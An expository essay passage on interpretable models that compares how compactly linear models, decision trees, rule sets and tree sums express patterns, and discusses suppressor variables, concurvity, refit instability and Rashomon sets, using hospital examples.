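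The difference grows quickly with the number of symptoms. "At least 6 of 11" takes 11 weights, 462 rules or 924 leaves. The tree is large because its branches never rejoin, so patients with different symptoms can end up on separate branches even when they have the same number of symptoms, which is all that matters. Barceló and colleagues studied diagrams in which branches may merge. Such a diagram needs only 9 tests for "at least 3 of 5", compared with 19 for the tree.

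### Two patterns that no weighted sum can express

Suppose some weights a, b, c and d and a threshold t expressed the two-pairs pattern. Patients with only A and B, or only C and D, are positive, so a + b and c + d are both at least t. Adding these gives a + b + c + d ≥ 2t. But patients with only A and C, or only B and D, are negative, so a + c and b + d are both below t. Adding these gives a + b + c + d < 2t, which is a contradiction.

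The same method shows that no linear model can express the switch pattern. Patients with only A and B are positive, and so are patients with only C, which gives a + b + c ≥ 2t. Patients with only A and C are negative, and so are patients with only B, which gives a + b + c < 2t, a contradiction. Additive models can't express either pattern, because a curve over a yes-or-no feature takes only two values and is therefore equivalent to a weight.

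A linear model can still approximate both patterns. A scoring system that gives 2 points each for A and B and 1 point each for C and D, with a threshold of 4, gets 15 of the 16 possible combinations in the two-pairs pattern right. It fails only for patients who have C and D but neither A nor B. For the switch pattern, a system that gives 1 point for A, 2 for B and 1 for C, with a threshold of 3, gets 7 of the 8 combinations right and fails only for patients with C alone. Whether such a model is accurate enough depends on how many of these patients the hospital sees.

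Trees can express both patterns, but the two-pairs pattern forces a tree to repeat tests. A patient who lacks A still needs the tests for C and D, and so does a patient who has A but lacks B. The tree contains the same three-leaf branch twice, plus one leaf for patients with both A and B. With five pairs, the rule set has five rules, while a tree built in the same way has 63 leaves.

A tree can represent the switch pattern with four leaves, but whether CART finds that tree depends on how common each feature is in the data. At each step, CART chooses the split that best separates the outcomes. If each feature is a fair coin toss, half the patients are readmitted with or without A, so splitting on A doesn't help. Splitting on B gives readmission rates of 75% and 25%, so CART starts with B, or equally with C, and ends up with six leaves. If instead 90% of patients have B and 10% have C, splitting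 on A gives rates of 90% and 10%, so CART starts with A and finds the four-leaf tree.

Vu and Watson (2026) prove in *Minimax Rates and Spectral Distillation for Tree Ensembles* that a greedy learner can keep ignoring a split that is useless by itself but necessary for a later one, as long as some other split offers any gain.

### The same model on different data

The examples so far show dependence through fitting. The same patterns also show dependence at a fixed model.

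Suppose a hospital uses the two-pairs rule set, and none of its patients has both C and D. The second rule then never applies, and "A and B" determines every prediction. The equivalent tree shrinks from seven leaves to three. A linear threshold can now express the pattern too, with 1 point each for A and B and a threshold of 2.

One could object that the model still has two rules, and that the shorter version is safe only until a patient has both C and D. If C and D are drugs that doctors avoid combining, the rare patient who takes both may be the reason for the second rule. The shorter version is therefore enough to explain the predictions this hospital has made, but not to check what the model would do with other patients.

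The average number of tests the counting tree needs per patient depends on how common the symptoms are. If each symptom independently has a 50% chance of being present, the tree needs three tests for 25% of patients, four for 37.5% and five for 37.5%, an average of 4.125. If the chance is 10%, the proportions are 73.0%, 22.1% and 4.9%, and the average falls to about 3.32. The share who reach the single leaf for patients without the first three symptoms rises from 12.5% to 72.9%.

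This helps someone who applies the tree to one patient after another, but not an auditor who needs to check all 20 leaves. It also gives the tree no advantage over the scoring system, because a person adding up points can also stop at the third yes or third no.

### Why trees do badly on additive data

Real data have noise and continuous features, so a model has to estimate the pattern rather than express a known one. In *A cautionary tale on fitting decision trees to data from additive models*, Tan, Agarwal and Yu (2021) studied how well trees can do this when the true pattern is a sum of smooth curves, one for each relevant feature. Here n is the number of training examples and s is the number of relevant features.

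The result covers trees with two properties. The first is *leaf-only averaging*, which means the tree predicts a patient's outcome by averaging the outcomes of only the training patients in the same leaf. CART and most other tree algorithms work this way. The second is *honesty*, which means the algorithm chooses the splits using one sample and calculates the averages using another.

For such trees, the expected squared error can't shrink faster than n^(−2/(s+2)). For methods designed for additive data, the best possible rate is n^(−2/3) for any fixed s, once n is large. The two rates are equal when only one feature matters (s = 1), and the gap between them widens as s grows.

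| Relevant features (s) | Tree error shrinks as | Extra data a tree needs to halve its error | Extra data an additive method needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | n^(−2/3) | 2.8 times | 2.8 times |
| 2 | n^(−1/2) | 4 times | 2.8 times |
| 10 | n^(−1/6) | 64 times | 2.8 times |
| 20 | n^(−1/11) | 2,048 times | 2.8 times |

A rough calculation shows where the tree's rate comes from. Dividing each of s features into r parts takes L = r^s leaves. Within a leaf, each feature still varies over 1/r of its range, which causes a squared error proportional to 1/r², or L^(−2/s). Adding leaves reduces this error but puts fewer patients in each leaf, so noise in the averages adds an error proportional to L/n. The total error is lowest when the two errors are about equal, which happens at about n^(s/(s+2)) leaves and gives an error of about n^(−2/(s+2)).

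This calculation also gives the size of the most accurate tree. With ten relevant features and a million patients, it would have about 100,000 leaves, ignoring constants, whereas an additive model of the same data would have ten curves.

The theorem gives explicit constants, so one can calculate the bound for a particular case. Let the outcome be the sum of ten independent features, each spread evenly between 0 and 1, plus noise with a variance of 0.01. With 1,000 examples, the tree's expected squared error is at least 0.147, which is about 18% of the sum's variance of 0.83. With a million examples, the bound is still about 6% of the variance. Ordinary linear regression on 1,000 examples would have an error of about 0.0005, even with 40 irrelevant features.

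The bound applies to optimal trees as well as greedy ones, because it holds even if somebody who knows the true pattern chooses the splits. Tan and colleagues attribute the inefficiency to leaf-only averaging. In additive data, age has the same effect at every blood pressure, so every patient provides information about that effect, but a tree bases each prediction on only the patients in one leaf.

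The honesty requirement is a limitation, because ordinary CART uses the same data to choose the splits and compute the averages. In simulations with 50 features, 10 or 20 of them relevant, honest CART nearly achieved the theoretical rate. Ordinary CART had a higher error but improved at a similar rate. Random forests, which average many varied trees, improved noticeably faster, but still more slowly than the best additive methods can.

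The rates in the table apply to continuous features. With s relevant yes-or-no features, a tree can represent any pattern exactly with at most 2^s leaves, so Tan and colleagues prove a bound of a different form for that case.

### Data that suit trees

Trees have the advantage when different features matter for different groups of patients, as in the switch pattern. *On the Statistical Optimality of Optimal Decision Trees* (Xu, Ghosh and Tan, 2026) studies functions that depend on different features in different regions of the input space. It proves that optimal trees, which have the lowest training error for their size, learn such functions at the best rate any method can achieve, apart from logarithmic factors.

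For functions with the highest smoothness that trees can exploit, this rate is again n^(−2/(s+2)), but s is now the largest number of features that matter within any one region. If readmission depends on a different laboratory value in each of ten age bands, only one value matters in each band, so s is 1 and the error shrinks as n^(−2/3). If readmission depends on the sum of all ten values, s is 10 and the error shrinks as n^(−1/6). An additive model can represent the sum easily, but it can't make a laboratory value matter in one age band and not in another.

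Xu and colleagues also analyse how accuracy improves with the number of leaves, L, which matters when someone limits a tree's size to keep it readable. For the age bands, the error from having too few leaves falls as 1/L², so doubling the leaves cuts it to a quarter. For the sum of ten values, halving the error takes about 32 times as many leaves. A limit of 20 leaves might therefore reduce accuracy slightly on one dataset and greatly on another with the same columns.

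These theorems explain when a form should do well, but benchmarks are needed to find out how often real datasets are additive or divided into regions.

### Adding up small trees

One response is to combine the two forms. *Fast Interpretable Greedy-Tree Sums* (Tan, Singh and colleagues, 2022) introduced FIGS, an algorithm that fits several small trees and adds up their outputs. Suppose a patient gets 1 point for a high temperature and 1 point for having both diabetes and a recent admission. Two separate trees need three splits in total, one for the first point and two for the second. A single tree needs at least five, because the second tree has to appear under both leaves of the first. In general, to reproduce the sum of several unrelated trees, a single tree needs as many leaves as the product of their leaf counts.

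FIGS starts with no trees and adds one split at a time. Each split can divide a leaf of any existing tree or start a new tree. FIGS chooses the split that best explains the residuals, which are the differences between the actual outcomes and the trees' current total prediction. It stops when it reaches a limit on the total number of splits.

A sum of trees can express all three patterns compactly. The counting pattern takes five one-split trees and a threshold of 3, so it needs 5 splits instead of the 19 in a single tree. The two-pairs pattern takes two trees with two splits each, or 4 splits instead of 6, and the switch pattern takes one tree with 3 splits. FIGS may not find these models, because it chooses splits greedily, as CART does.

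Tan and colleagues compared FIGS with CART and other rule-based methods on 15 classification and regression datasets. With very few splits, FIGS predicted better on average, and its advantage was greater on larger datasets. On credit and recidivism datasets, it beat a random forest of 100 trees with fewer than 15 splits. On a diabetes dataset with 768 patients, it did very well with fewer than ten splits but then began to overfit.

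They also used FIGS to predict which injured children needed urgent attention, with models of at most 16 splits. In the table below, *sensitivity* is the share of injured children that the model detects, and *specificity* is the share of uninjured children that it rules out. Each entry gives the specificity of CART, then FIGS, in percent.

| Type of injury | Sensitivity at least 92% | Sensitivity at least 96% | Sensitivity at least 98% |
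|---|---|---|---|
| Traumatic brain injury | 20.9 / 23.8 | 7.8 / 12.1 | 2.1 / 0.4 |
| Cervical spine injury | 38.6 / 39.1 | 1.5 / 24.2 | 1.1 / 16.7 |
| Intra-abdominal injury | 11.8 / 32.1 | 1.6 / 1.4 | 1.4 / 0.0 |

FIGS did much better than CART on spine injuries at high sensitivity and on abdominal injuries at 92% sensitivity, but slightly worse in three of the nine comparisons. The advantage of adding trees therefore depended on the sensitivity doctors required and varied even among these three emergency datasets.

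The theory behind FIGS explains why it can avoid the lower bound for single trees. Suppose the features fall into independent blocks, and the outcome is a sum of smooth functions, one per block. If someone who knows the pattern chooses the trees' structure, the error of a sum of trees depends on the size of the largest block instead of the total number of relevant features. With ten blocks of one feature each, the error shrinks as n^(−2/3), where n is the number of training examples. Tan and colleagues also prove that, with unlimited data, FIGS never mixes features from different blocks in one tree. They caution that separate trees in a fitted model don't prove that the real causes are separate.

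Adding trees together also makes a prediction harder to work out than with a single tree, because a leaf no longer gives the full prediction and the reader has to go through every tree and add up the results. The benchmark comparison counts a split in FIGS as equal to a split in CART, which is convenient but leaves out this extra work. Any common measure of complexity would have to include it.

### Can better features remove the difference?

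All the counts so far depend on which features the modeller starts with. If the hospital adds a column for the number of symptoms, a tree can express the counting pattern with one split. If it adds a column for "A and B" and another for "C and D", a linear model can express the two-pairs pattern with 1 point for each and a threshold of 1. The switch pattern also becomes linear, with columns for "A and B" and "C without A". One could therefore argue that a pattern looks long or short in a given form only because of how the data were recorded.

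Panton, Leech and Aitchison (2023) develop a version of this argument in *Decision trees compensate for model misspecification*. They use boosted trees, which add up the predictions of many trees trained one after another. If every tree has only one split, the model is additive. Deeper trees allow interactions, in which the effect of one feature depends on another, so when deeper trees do better, people often conclude that the data contain interactions. Panton and colleagues show that deeper trees can also do better because the modeller has made a wrong assumption.

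Their example is a table of gemstone prices:

| | Small | Large |
|---|---|---|
| Red | $100 | $300 |
| Blue | $200 | $600 |

An additive model of a stone's price starts at $100, adds $100 for blue and $200 for large, and needs an interaction term to add another $200 for stones that are both. A multiplicative model starts at $100, doubles the price for blue and triples it for large, with no interaction term. Taking the logarithm of the price turns the multiplicative model into an additive one, so an additive model needs no interaction term if the modeller predicts log price instead of price.

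In one experiment, Panton and colleagues generated outcomes by adding three multiplicative processes, each depending on the same four yes-or-no features. One-split trees had an average absolute error of 2.94, and doubling the number of trees didn't help. Trees of depth 3 reduced the error to 2.02. A sum of three multiplicative parts had the same error with 15 coefficients. With eight features, this kind of model had 27 coefficients and an error of 2.74, slightly lower than the 2.77 of the best boosted trees.

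Another experiment varied the learning rate. The outcome was a simple sum of ten coin tosses plus noise, which is ideal for one-split trees. At a low learning rate, with the model still undertrained, trees of depth 3 beat trees of depth 1 by 0.85 to 1.09. With the best learning rate for each, depth 1 won by 0.79 to 0.82. In the remaining scenarios, deeper trees made up for relevant features missing from the data or for a hidden mixture of two populations. Panton and colleagues recommend correcting the wrong assumption and returning to an interpretable model rather than using deep trees to compensate.

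That is good advice when you can identify the mistake, but they tested it only on synthetic data, where they already knew the correct form. Some problems are also hard to fix. They consider modelling the missing features impractical and suggest looking for more data instead.

The argument shows that a model's length means little unless one says which features the model uses. It doesn't restore a ranking of model classes that holds for every dataset, because the right transformation depends on the pattern. Suppose the large blue stone cost $400 instead of $600. The prices would then be additive, and taking logarithms would create an interaction, since blue would double the price of a small stone but raise that of a large one by only a third. To choose between the two scales, the modeller has to look at the prices or know how jewellers set them.

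Readers may also not recognise new features, as Lipton objects, though a doctor would easily understand "number of symptoms". In the extreme case, the modeller could add a column containing the finished prediction. Every form would then be as short as possible, and the only difficulty would be explaining that column.

Transforming a feature doesn't affect all forms equally. Replacing age with its logarithm changes what a linear model can express but not a tree's size, because a split at age 70 becomes a split at the logarithm of 70. Trees have more trouble with features whose effect rises and falls repeatedly, since each change of direction may take another split. *Empowering Decision Trees via Shape Function Branching* (Upadhya and Cohen, 2025) addresses this by building the transformation into the tree. Each node applies a curve to one feature, and the curve's value decides which branch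 a case takes. In the paper's toy example, this reduces a tree from six splits to two.

Upadhya and Cohen prove that the saving can be arbitrarily large for suitably chosen patterns. The average gain on 26 real classification datasets was smaller. At a maximum depth of 6, their basic greedy version had a test accuracy of 86.2%, compared with 85.1% for CART. A version with three-way branches reached 85.9% at depth 4, but a three-way tree of that depth can have up to 81 leaves, compared with 64 for an ordinary tree of depth 6. They acknowledge that a node with a curve can be harder to read than a simple threshold, and they leave it to future user studies to test whether the smaller tree makes up for this.

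## When is a short model still misleading or unreadable?

A model with three weights or three tests can still be hard to interpret, because interpretability also depends on what the features mean and how they relate to each other in the data.

### Features that nobody can read

Suppose the hospital compresses its 40 columns by principal component analysis (PCA), which replaces them with a few weighted sums that capture most of their variation. A linear model might then be

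score = 0.8 × PC1 − 1.3 × PC2 + 0.4 × PC3

A linear model on three principal components has only three weights, but if each component is a weighted sum of 40 columns, the full calculation involves another 120. Multiplying these out gives an equivalent model on the original columns, which has readable features but up to 40 weights instead of three. A tree on the same components is harder to rewrite because each test, such as "PC1 is above 2", becomes an inequality with up to 40 terms, and a tree with three tests may contain three of these inequalities.

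Pixels cause a different problem, because the same pixel can show different things in different images. The test "pixel (112, 87) is brighter than 140" is easy to understand, but that pixel of a chest X-ray shows different tissue if the patient stands two centimetres to the left. Rewriting the model in terms of the original features can't help, because the pixels are already the original features.

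In their 2025 formalization, Guidotti and colleagues therefore set a condition for the features as well as the model. Each feature must have a single meaning that is clear to the user without further explanation. Pixels meet this condition only when grouped into recognisable shapes or objects. A model on transformed features meets it only if users can understand the transformation or somebody maps it back to the original features. They then assume that suitable features can always be found or constructed, whatever the type of data. This lets them treat images like tables in the rest of the theory, but it leaves the hardest part, producing those features, to whoever prepares the data.

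Even features with plain English names can confuse people. *The Need for Interpretable Features* (Zytek, Arnaldo and colleagues, 2022) describes work with experts in five fields, including child welfare, where social workers decide which reports of possible abuse to investigate. A lasso, a linear regression that pushes many weights to zero during training, gave the social workers a risk score from 1 to 20. Its more than 400 input features were made by hand and described in ordinary language. In user studies, most of the confusion and distrust still came from the features, not from the model or the type of explanation. Some features had awkward wording, such as "role of child is sibling is FALSE". Others seemed unrelated to abuse. One expert couldn't imagine why missing birth dates for both parents would lower a child's risk.

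Zytek and colleagues distinguish several properties of features. A *readable* feature has a name that users can decode, an *understandable* one refers to something they can reason about, and a *meaningful* one is something they have reason to connect with the outcome. The missing birth dates are understandable but not meaningful. The right feature also depends on the user. Security analysts, for example, found raw network logs more useful than the features calculated from them. Zytek and colleagues reviewed 106 papers that mention interpretable features. Only 30 offered even a brief definition, and only one measured in a user study how interpretable features were.

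Some of these problems are easy to fix without changing any predictions. A developer can display ages in years instead of standardized units, or show "gender: female" instead of "gender is female: TRUE". But better wording can't make the missing birth dates meaningful, because their connection with risk depends on how the records were created.

### Weights on features unrelated to the outcome

Suppose a laboratory analyser measures the severity of an infection, but its readings drift from day to day. The hospital also records the analyser's reading for a blank sample, which is only the drift. The figures in this example are invented.

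| Patient | True severity | Drift | Reading (x₁) | Blank (x₂) | x₁ − x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| B | 2 | 5 | 7 | 5 | 2 |
| C | 6 | 1 | 7 | 1 | 6 |
| D | 6 | 5 | 11 | 5 | 6 |

The blank is unrelated to severity, since it averages 3 for both the mild and the severe cases. Yet the best linear model is x₁ − x₂, which gives the severity exactly. Without the blank, the best linear model explains only half the variance in severity, because B and C have the same reading. Someone who treats weights as importance will conclude that the blank matters as much as the reading, and that a high blank indicates mild infection.

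Statisticians call a feature like the blank a *suppressor variable*. The example follows one in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013), where one channel records a brain signal plus a distractor, such as the heartbeat, and another records only the distractor.

In their second example, the best linear classifier gives the uninformative channel twice the weight of the informative one. The informative channel alone has a correlation of 0.83 with the correct class, the uninformative one has 0.04, and the weighted combination reaches 0.92. The factor of two depends partly on units. If both channels had the same overall spread, the uninformative one would get a little under half the weight of the other, which is still far from zero.

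Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, derived a general formula for two features with correlated noise, where only the first is related to the outcome. If the noise has standard deviations s₁ and s₂ and correlation c, the best weights satisfy

w₂ / w₁ = −c × s₁ / s₂

The relative weight of the unrelated feature therefore depends only on the noise. If the noise in the two features has a correlation of 0.8 and is twice as large in the first feature as in the second, w₂ is −1.6 times w₁.

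*cc-Shapley* (Martin and Haufe, 2026) explains suppression as *collider bias*: two unrelated causes become associated when we hold fixed something they both affect. Severity and drift are unrelated among the four patients, but among those with a reading of 7, the one with low drift has the severe infection. A linear model's weight on the blank reflects this conditional association.

The weights are correct for prediction. Haufe and Meinecke's group distinguishes a *backward* model, which recovers a signal from the data, from a *forward* model, which describes how the signal produced the data. A device that lets a paralysed patient communicate through brain signals needs an accurate backward model, but a surgeon deciding where to cut needs a forward model, because a large weight in a backward model may belong to a region unrelated to the function in question.

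Making the model sparser doesn't solve the problem. The analyser model has only two weights, and removing either makes it less accurate. In simulated brain recordings, Haufe and colleagues found that sparsity brought the fitted weights somewhat closer to the true pattern of the signal across channels, but less so than ordinary shrinkage. The correlation with the true pattern was 0.44 for unregularized weights, 0.65 for a method that sets many weights to zero, and 0.76 for a method that shrinks weights without setting them to zero.

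### The same weights with two meanings

Another hospital might use x₁ − x₂ to predict how much fluid a patient retains, where x₁ is fluid intake and x₂ is fluid output. If intake and output vary independently, both are related to the outcome, and higher output goes with less retention. The weights are 1 and −1 in both hospitals, but a reader who takes them to mean that both features are related to the outcome would be right only in the second.

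How to interpret a model can depend on its dataset, even when the model stays the same. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024) argue in *Explainable AI needs formalization* that weights which cancel noise in correlated features would have a completely different interpretation if the features were independent. They conclude that nobody can interpret even a simple model unambiguously without knowing the distribution of its training data or the process that produced the data.

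The remedy from 2013 is to calculate the covariance between each feature and the model's output. This requires the dataset as well as the weights. In the analyser example, the covariance is 4 for the reading and 0 for the blank. In the fluid example, if intake and output vary equally, the two covariances are equal in size and opposite in sign. In the simulated brain recordings, each pattern calculated this way had a correlation of at least 0.96 with the true pattern.

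These covariances can't replace the weights, however, because they don't show how the prediction changes when one input changes alone. If a clerk types the blank as 9 instead of 5, the predicted severity falls by 4, even though the blank's covariance with the output is zero. If the analyser drifts by another 4 units, the reading and the blank rise together and the prediction stays the same. Whether the model "uses" the blank therefore depends on whether the blank changes alone or with the reading.

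Part of the dispute is therefore about what "important" means. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) defines an important feature as one that is statistically dependent on the outcome, which rules out the blank. But someone checking for typing errors would reasonably call the blank important.

The distinction also matters when an auditor looks for discrimination. A hiring model may have a nonzero weight on sex because it favours one sex, or because the weight corrects for a sex-related difference in another feature that would otherwise distort the prediction. The auditor can't tell which from the weight alone.

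Trees and rules can also contain suppressors. A tree for the four patients might predict a mild infection for readings below 5 and a severe one for readings above 9, and test the blank only for readings in between. The tree shows more clearly than a weight of −1 that the blank matters in combination with the reading. But a reader who sees the rule "if the reading is between 5 and 9 and the blank is above 3, predict a mild infection" could still conclude that a high blank is a good sign.

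### Curves that cancel each other out

Suppose the hospital counts both admissions and discharges, and the two numbers are equal for every patient. Then 1.2 × admissions gives the same predictions as 3.2 × admissions − 2 × discharges. Both versions fit the data equally well, but in the second, discharges seem to protect patients.

Additive models have a more general form of this problem, called *concurvity*. It occurs when a function of one feature approximately equals a sum of functions of other features, even if the features are not linearly correlated. The modeller can then add any multiple of that function to the first feature's curve and subtract the same multiple of the other functions from their features' curves, with almost no effect on the predictions.

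In *Challenges in interpretability of additive models*, Zhang, Martinelli and John (2025) used simulated data to show that two almost equally accurate models can lead a reader to different conclusions about what affects the outcome. The outcome depended directly on three of seven features, X₁, X₅ and X₆, but X₅ was the square of X₃ plus a little noise. A neural additive model with the correct three features had a test error of 0.528. Replacing X₅ with X₃ raised the error to 0.539, a difference about as large as the variation between training runs.

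Some modellers penalize correlation between curves to make the result more stable. In another simulation, Zhang and colleagues found that this penalty made the curves less correlated, but the curves still depended on each other nonlinearly. They suggest showing experts several models from the Rashomon set, the set of models with nearly equal accuracy, instead of only the best one.

Suppressors affect additive models too. In *Correcting misinterpretations of additive models*, Clark, Wilming and colleagues (2025) adapted the covariance method to curves and applied it to hospital records from the MIMIC-IV database. The model predicting death used some features that carried no information about the outcome. Others were somewhat informative, but the model used them in the opposite direction. Still others were predictive on their own, but the full model didn't use them. The steepness of a feature's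 curve therefore doesn't prove whether the feature is related to the outcome.

Single trees and rule lists avoid concurvity in this sense because they have no separate terms that can cancel out. If admissions and discharges are equal, a tree splits on one of them. The choice is arbitrary, and a reader may wrongly conclude that the other column doesn't matter. Sums of trees, such as those FIGS produces, do have terms that can cancel.

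### Models that change when refitted

Removing one of the eight hospital patients can change the tree that CART learns. With all eight, "two or more admissions" is one of the two best first splits. Without patient 7, a 63-year-old with three admissions and no diabetes, the best first split is diabetes. CART then needs only one more test, and the tree predicts readmission for diabetics over 56. It classifies the other seven patients correctly without using admissions, but misclassifies patient 7.

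Guidotti and Ruggieri (2018), in *Assessing the Stability of Interpretable Models*, tested how often this kind of change happens on real data. They used ten public datasets with 208 to 581,012 rows. They divided each dataset into ten parts and trained a model on each choice of nine parts. Repeating this with five different divisions gave 50 models per setting. The study covered two tree algorithms, two rule learners and three kinds of linear regression, with and without methods for selecting features or rebalancing the data. It mainly measured how well the sets of features used by different models agreed.

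Linear models were the most stable and trees the least. The accuracy ranking was roughly the reverse, with linear models last. Selecting features beforehand made the models more stable, but rebalancing the data did not. The trees varied even though any two training sets shared about nine-tenths of their rows.

This ranking probably overrates linear models. Two of the three kinds, ordinary and ridge regression, normally give every feature a nonzero weight, so two such models count as using the same features even if their weights are very different. The brain-imaging work found that weights varied considerably even between recordings of the same person in the same session, although the covariances calculated from them were relatively stable.

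The comparison may also be unfair to short trees, because Guidotti and Ruggieri set no depth limit for CART by default. When they varied the minimum number of cases needed for a split in C4.5, another tree algorithm, larger trees also varied more in size. The study doesn't show how much a tree limited to four leaves would change.

An unstable tree is as easy to read as a stable one, but it can mislead readers who treat its choice of features as a discovery about what affects the outcome. They might conclude, for example, that admissions don't affect readmission because this month's tree leaves them out. If a hospital refits its model every month, the staff may also have to learn a new tree each time.

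### Which forms each problem affects

| Problem | Linear and additive models | Single trees and rules |
|---|---|---|
| Unreadable features | yes | yes |
| Suppressor variables | yes, as weights or curves | yes, as tests |
| Terms that cancel out | yes | no |
| Arbitrary choice between similar features | yes, if sparse | yes |
| Changes after refitting | often in the weights | often in the features used |

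Only the problem of terms that cancel out gives trees and rules a clear advantage as forms.

### Reading the model and reading the world

Räz's defence of the class claim suggests a reply to most of these objections. Nothing about the calculation x₁ − x₂ is hidden, so anybody can work out a patient's prediction and see how it changes if the blank is 9 instead of 5. The mistake is to treat a weight as a fact about infections. On this view, suppressors, concurvity and instability show that people can draw the wrong conclusions from a model that is still transparent.

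The reply is correct about the calculation, and that is enough for some purposes. Zhang and colleagues accept that a model with a single identifiable solution may suffice for automating decisions, which mainly requires predictable behaviour. But they say that anyone seeking insight into the data shouldn't rely on a single set of features.

The claim that interpretability belongs to the model class is less convincing when the features are unreadable, because a model can then be simulatable but not decomposable. A defender of the claim can blame the features instead of the model, but a nurse who calculates the three-component score by hand still can't check it against what she knows about the patient.

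The reply also leaves out many of the reasons people want interpretable models. A patient who asks how to avoid going back to hospital wants to change the outcome, not just the model's score. Entering a higher value for one input would lower the predicted severity of an infection without curing anyone. Haufe and colleagues argue that checking a model against expert knowledge, making discoveries and choosing what to change in the real world all require information about how the data arose, which no form of model contains.

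The class claim therefore still holds as a comparison of how easily people can follow different models' calculations. Simple forms also have an indirect advantage for understanding the world. Networks trained on the same data can use suppressors too, and the 2024 paper acknowledges that sparse models leave fewer features to investigate. With x₁ − x₂, asking the laboratory one question is enough to explain why the second weight is there. That question is still necessary because the fluid model has exactly the same weights.

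## Does the most accurate simple form change from dataset to dataset?

On some datasets, a model with only a few parts is almost as accurate as the best black box, while on others it is much less accurate. One explanation starts from the number of good models that a dataset allows.

### Counting the good models

The statistician Leo Breiman observed in 2001 that very different models often fit the same data about equally well. He called this the *Rashomon effect*, after a film in which four characters give conflicting accounts of the same crime. *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes* (Semenova, Rudin and Parr, 2019) defined a way to measure the effect.

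Let F be a model class, L(f) the average error of a model f on the training data, and f* the model in F with the lowest error. For a chosen margin θ, the *Rashomon set* is

R(F, θ) = { f in F : L(f) ≤ L(f*) + θ }

and the *Rashomon ratio* is the share of the class that belongs to it:

ratio = size of R(F, θ) / size of F

The size of a finite class is the number of models in it, and the size of a continuous class, such as linear models with decimal weights, is a volume.

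In the hospital example, 27 scoring systems give 0, 1 or 2 points each for repeated admissions, an age of 70 or over and diabetes, and predict readmission at 2 or more points. Only the original system classifies all eight patients correctly. If we allow one mistake in eight (θ = 12.5%), the Rashomon set has four members, so the Rashomon ratio is 4/27, or about 15%. One of the four gives 2 points for repeated admissions, 2 for diabetes and none for age. It uses two features instead of three and misclassifies only patient 5. If we allow two mistakes, the set grows to 14 systems, including one that uses only repeated admissions.

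When more models in a class are nearly as accurate as the best one, it is more likely that at least one of them is simple. Semenova, Rudin and Parr call the share of such models in a class the Rashomon ratio. The ratio depends on the dataset as well as the class, and they contrast it with VC dimension, a standard measure of a class's flexibility that is the same for every dataset.

### From many good models to a simple one

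Their theorems compare a complex class with a simpler class inside it, such as all linear models and the scoring systems among them. The first theorem assumes that at least one simple model has a true error within γ of the best complex model's, where the true error is the error on the whole population. Then, with probability at least 1 − ε, the training error of the best simple model is at most

true error of the best complex model + γ + √(ln(1/ε) / 2n)

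where n is the number of training examples and each prediction counts as an error of 0 or 1. With 1,000 patients and 95% confidence, the last term is 3.9 percentage points. A matching lower bound limits how far this training error can fall below the best complex model's true error, and it is tighter when the simple class is smaller.

Nobody can check the assumption directly, because it concerns patients the hospital hasn't seen. To show when it is likely to hold, Semenova, Rudin and Parr imagine drawing the simple class at random from the complex one. If a share r of the complex models are good, the chance that m draws include at least one good model is about 1 − (1 − r)^m. If the complex class has 100,000 models and 1% of them are good, a simple class of 526 models is enough for the guarantee to hold with 99% probability. If only 0.1% are good, the simple class needs 5,156 models.

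The three researchers acknowledge that simple classes used in practice aren't random samples. Real ratios are also far below 1%. When the researchers estimated the ratio for trees of depth 7 on 38 classification datasets, with a margin of 5 percentage points, even the large ratios were around 10^(−37) percent. At that rate, a random sample would need more than 10^39 models to be likely to include a good one.

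Another theorem replaces random sampling with two assumptions. The first is that a small change in a model's predictions causes only a small change in its error. The second is that every good complex model has a simple model within a distance δ. The number of good simple models is then at least the number of separate balls of radius δ that fit inside the Rashomon set, so a larger set guarantees more good simple models.

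The second assumption is important because forms differ in how well they approximate a given function. Trees, for instance, need very many leaves to approximate a smooth function of many features. A large Rashomon set is therefore a reason to expect that some simple model will do well, but a modeller can't infer from it which form that model will have.

In this work, five standard algorithms, including logistic regression and random forests, had training accuracies within about 5 percentage points of one another on the datasets with the largest ratios. Because the ratio is difficult to measure, an easier approach is to run several standard algorithms. If they all perform about equally well, a longer search for an accurate simple model is probably worthwhile.

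### How noise favours simple models

Rashomon ratios are often large for records about people, such as medical or criminal justice data. *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (Semenova, Chen and colleagues, 2023) attributes this to noise in the outcomes. For example, whether a patient returns to hospital depends partly on events after discharge that the data don't record. Clerks also make mistakes when recording outcomes. The paper describes four steps that lead from this noise to simpler models.

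In the first step, noise makes a model's errors more variable. Suppose a model is wrong for 10% of patients, and a clerk then flips 20% of the outcomes at random. The model now appears to be wrong for 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 26% of patients. An error that equals 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise has a variance of p(1 − p), so the variance rises from 0.09 to 0.19. The basic theorem assumes that every outcome has the same chance of being flipped, below one half. Semenova, Chen and colleagues also prove versions in which the noise depends on the features or is concentrated near the decision boundary.

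In the second step, higher variance leads to a larger gap between training error and true error. If k is the number of models in the class whose true error is within the margin, and σ² is the largest variance among them, then with probability at least 1 − ε the gap for each of these models is at most

(2/3n) ln(k/ε) + √((2σ²/n) ln(k/ε))

For a fixed k, raising the variance from 0.09 to 0.19 makes the second term about 46% larger. A higher upper limit doesn't prove that the gap is larger, and the paper offers the formula only as motivation. It also reports an experiment on four real datasets, in which the gap for trees of a fixed depth widened as the researchers added noise.

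The third step depends on the analyst, who notices the gap through cross-validation and switches to a simpler class. On the same four datasets, cross-validation led to shallower trees as the noise increased. In the fourth step, the simpler class has a larger Rashomon ratio, because making a class more complex adds bad models much faster than good ones. Semenova, Chen and colleagues prove this under some assumptions for trees of different depths and show it empirically on 19 datasets.

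The ratio can rise even when simplifying makes the best model worse, because the margin starts from the best model in the class. If the hospital only allows scoring systems with at most two features, 19 of the 27 remain, and the best of them makes one mistake, which is more than the best of the 27 makes. Nine of the 19 make at most one more mistake than that, so the ratio rises from 15% to 47%. The evidence that the simpler class predicts new patients at least as well comes from the cross-validation in the third step.

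Noise also directly shrinks the differences between models. If a share ρ of outcomes flips at random, the difference between two models' true error rates is multiplied by 1 − 2ρ. With 20% noise, a model that was 5 points worse than another appears only 3 points worse, so more models fall within any fixed margin.

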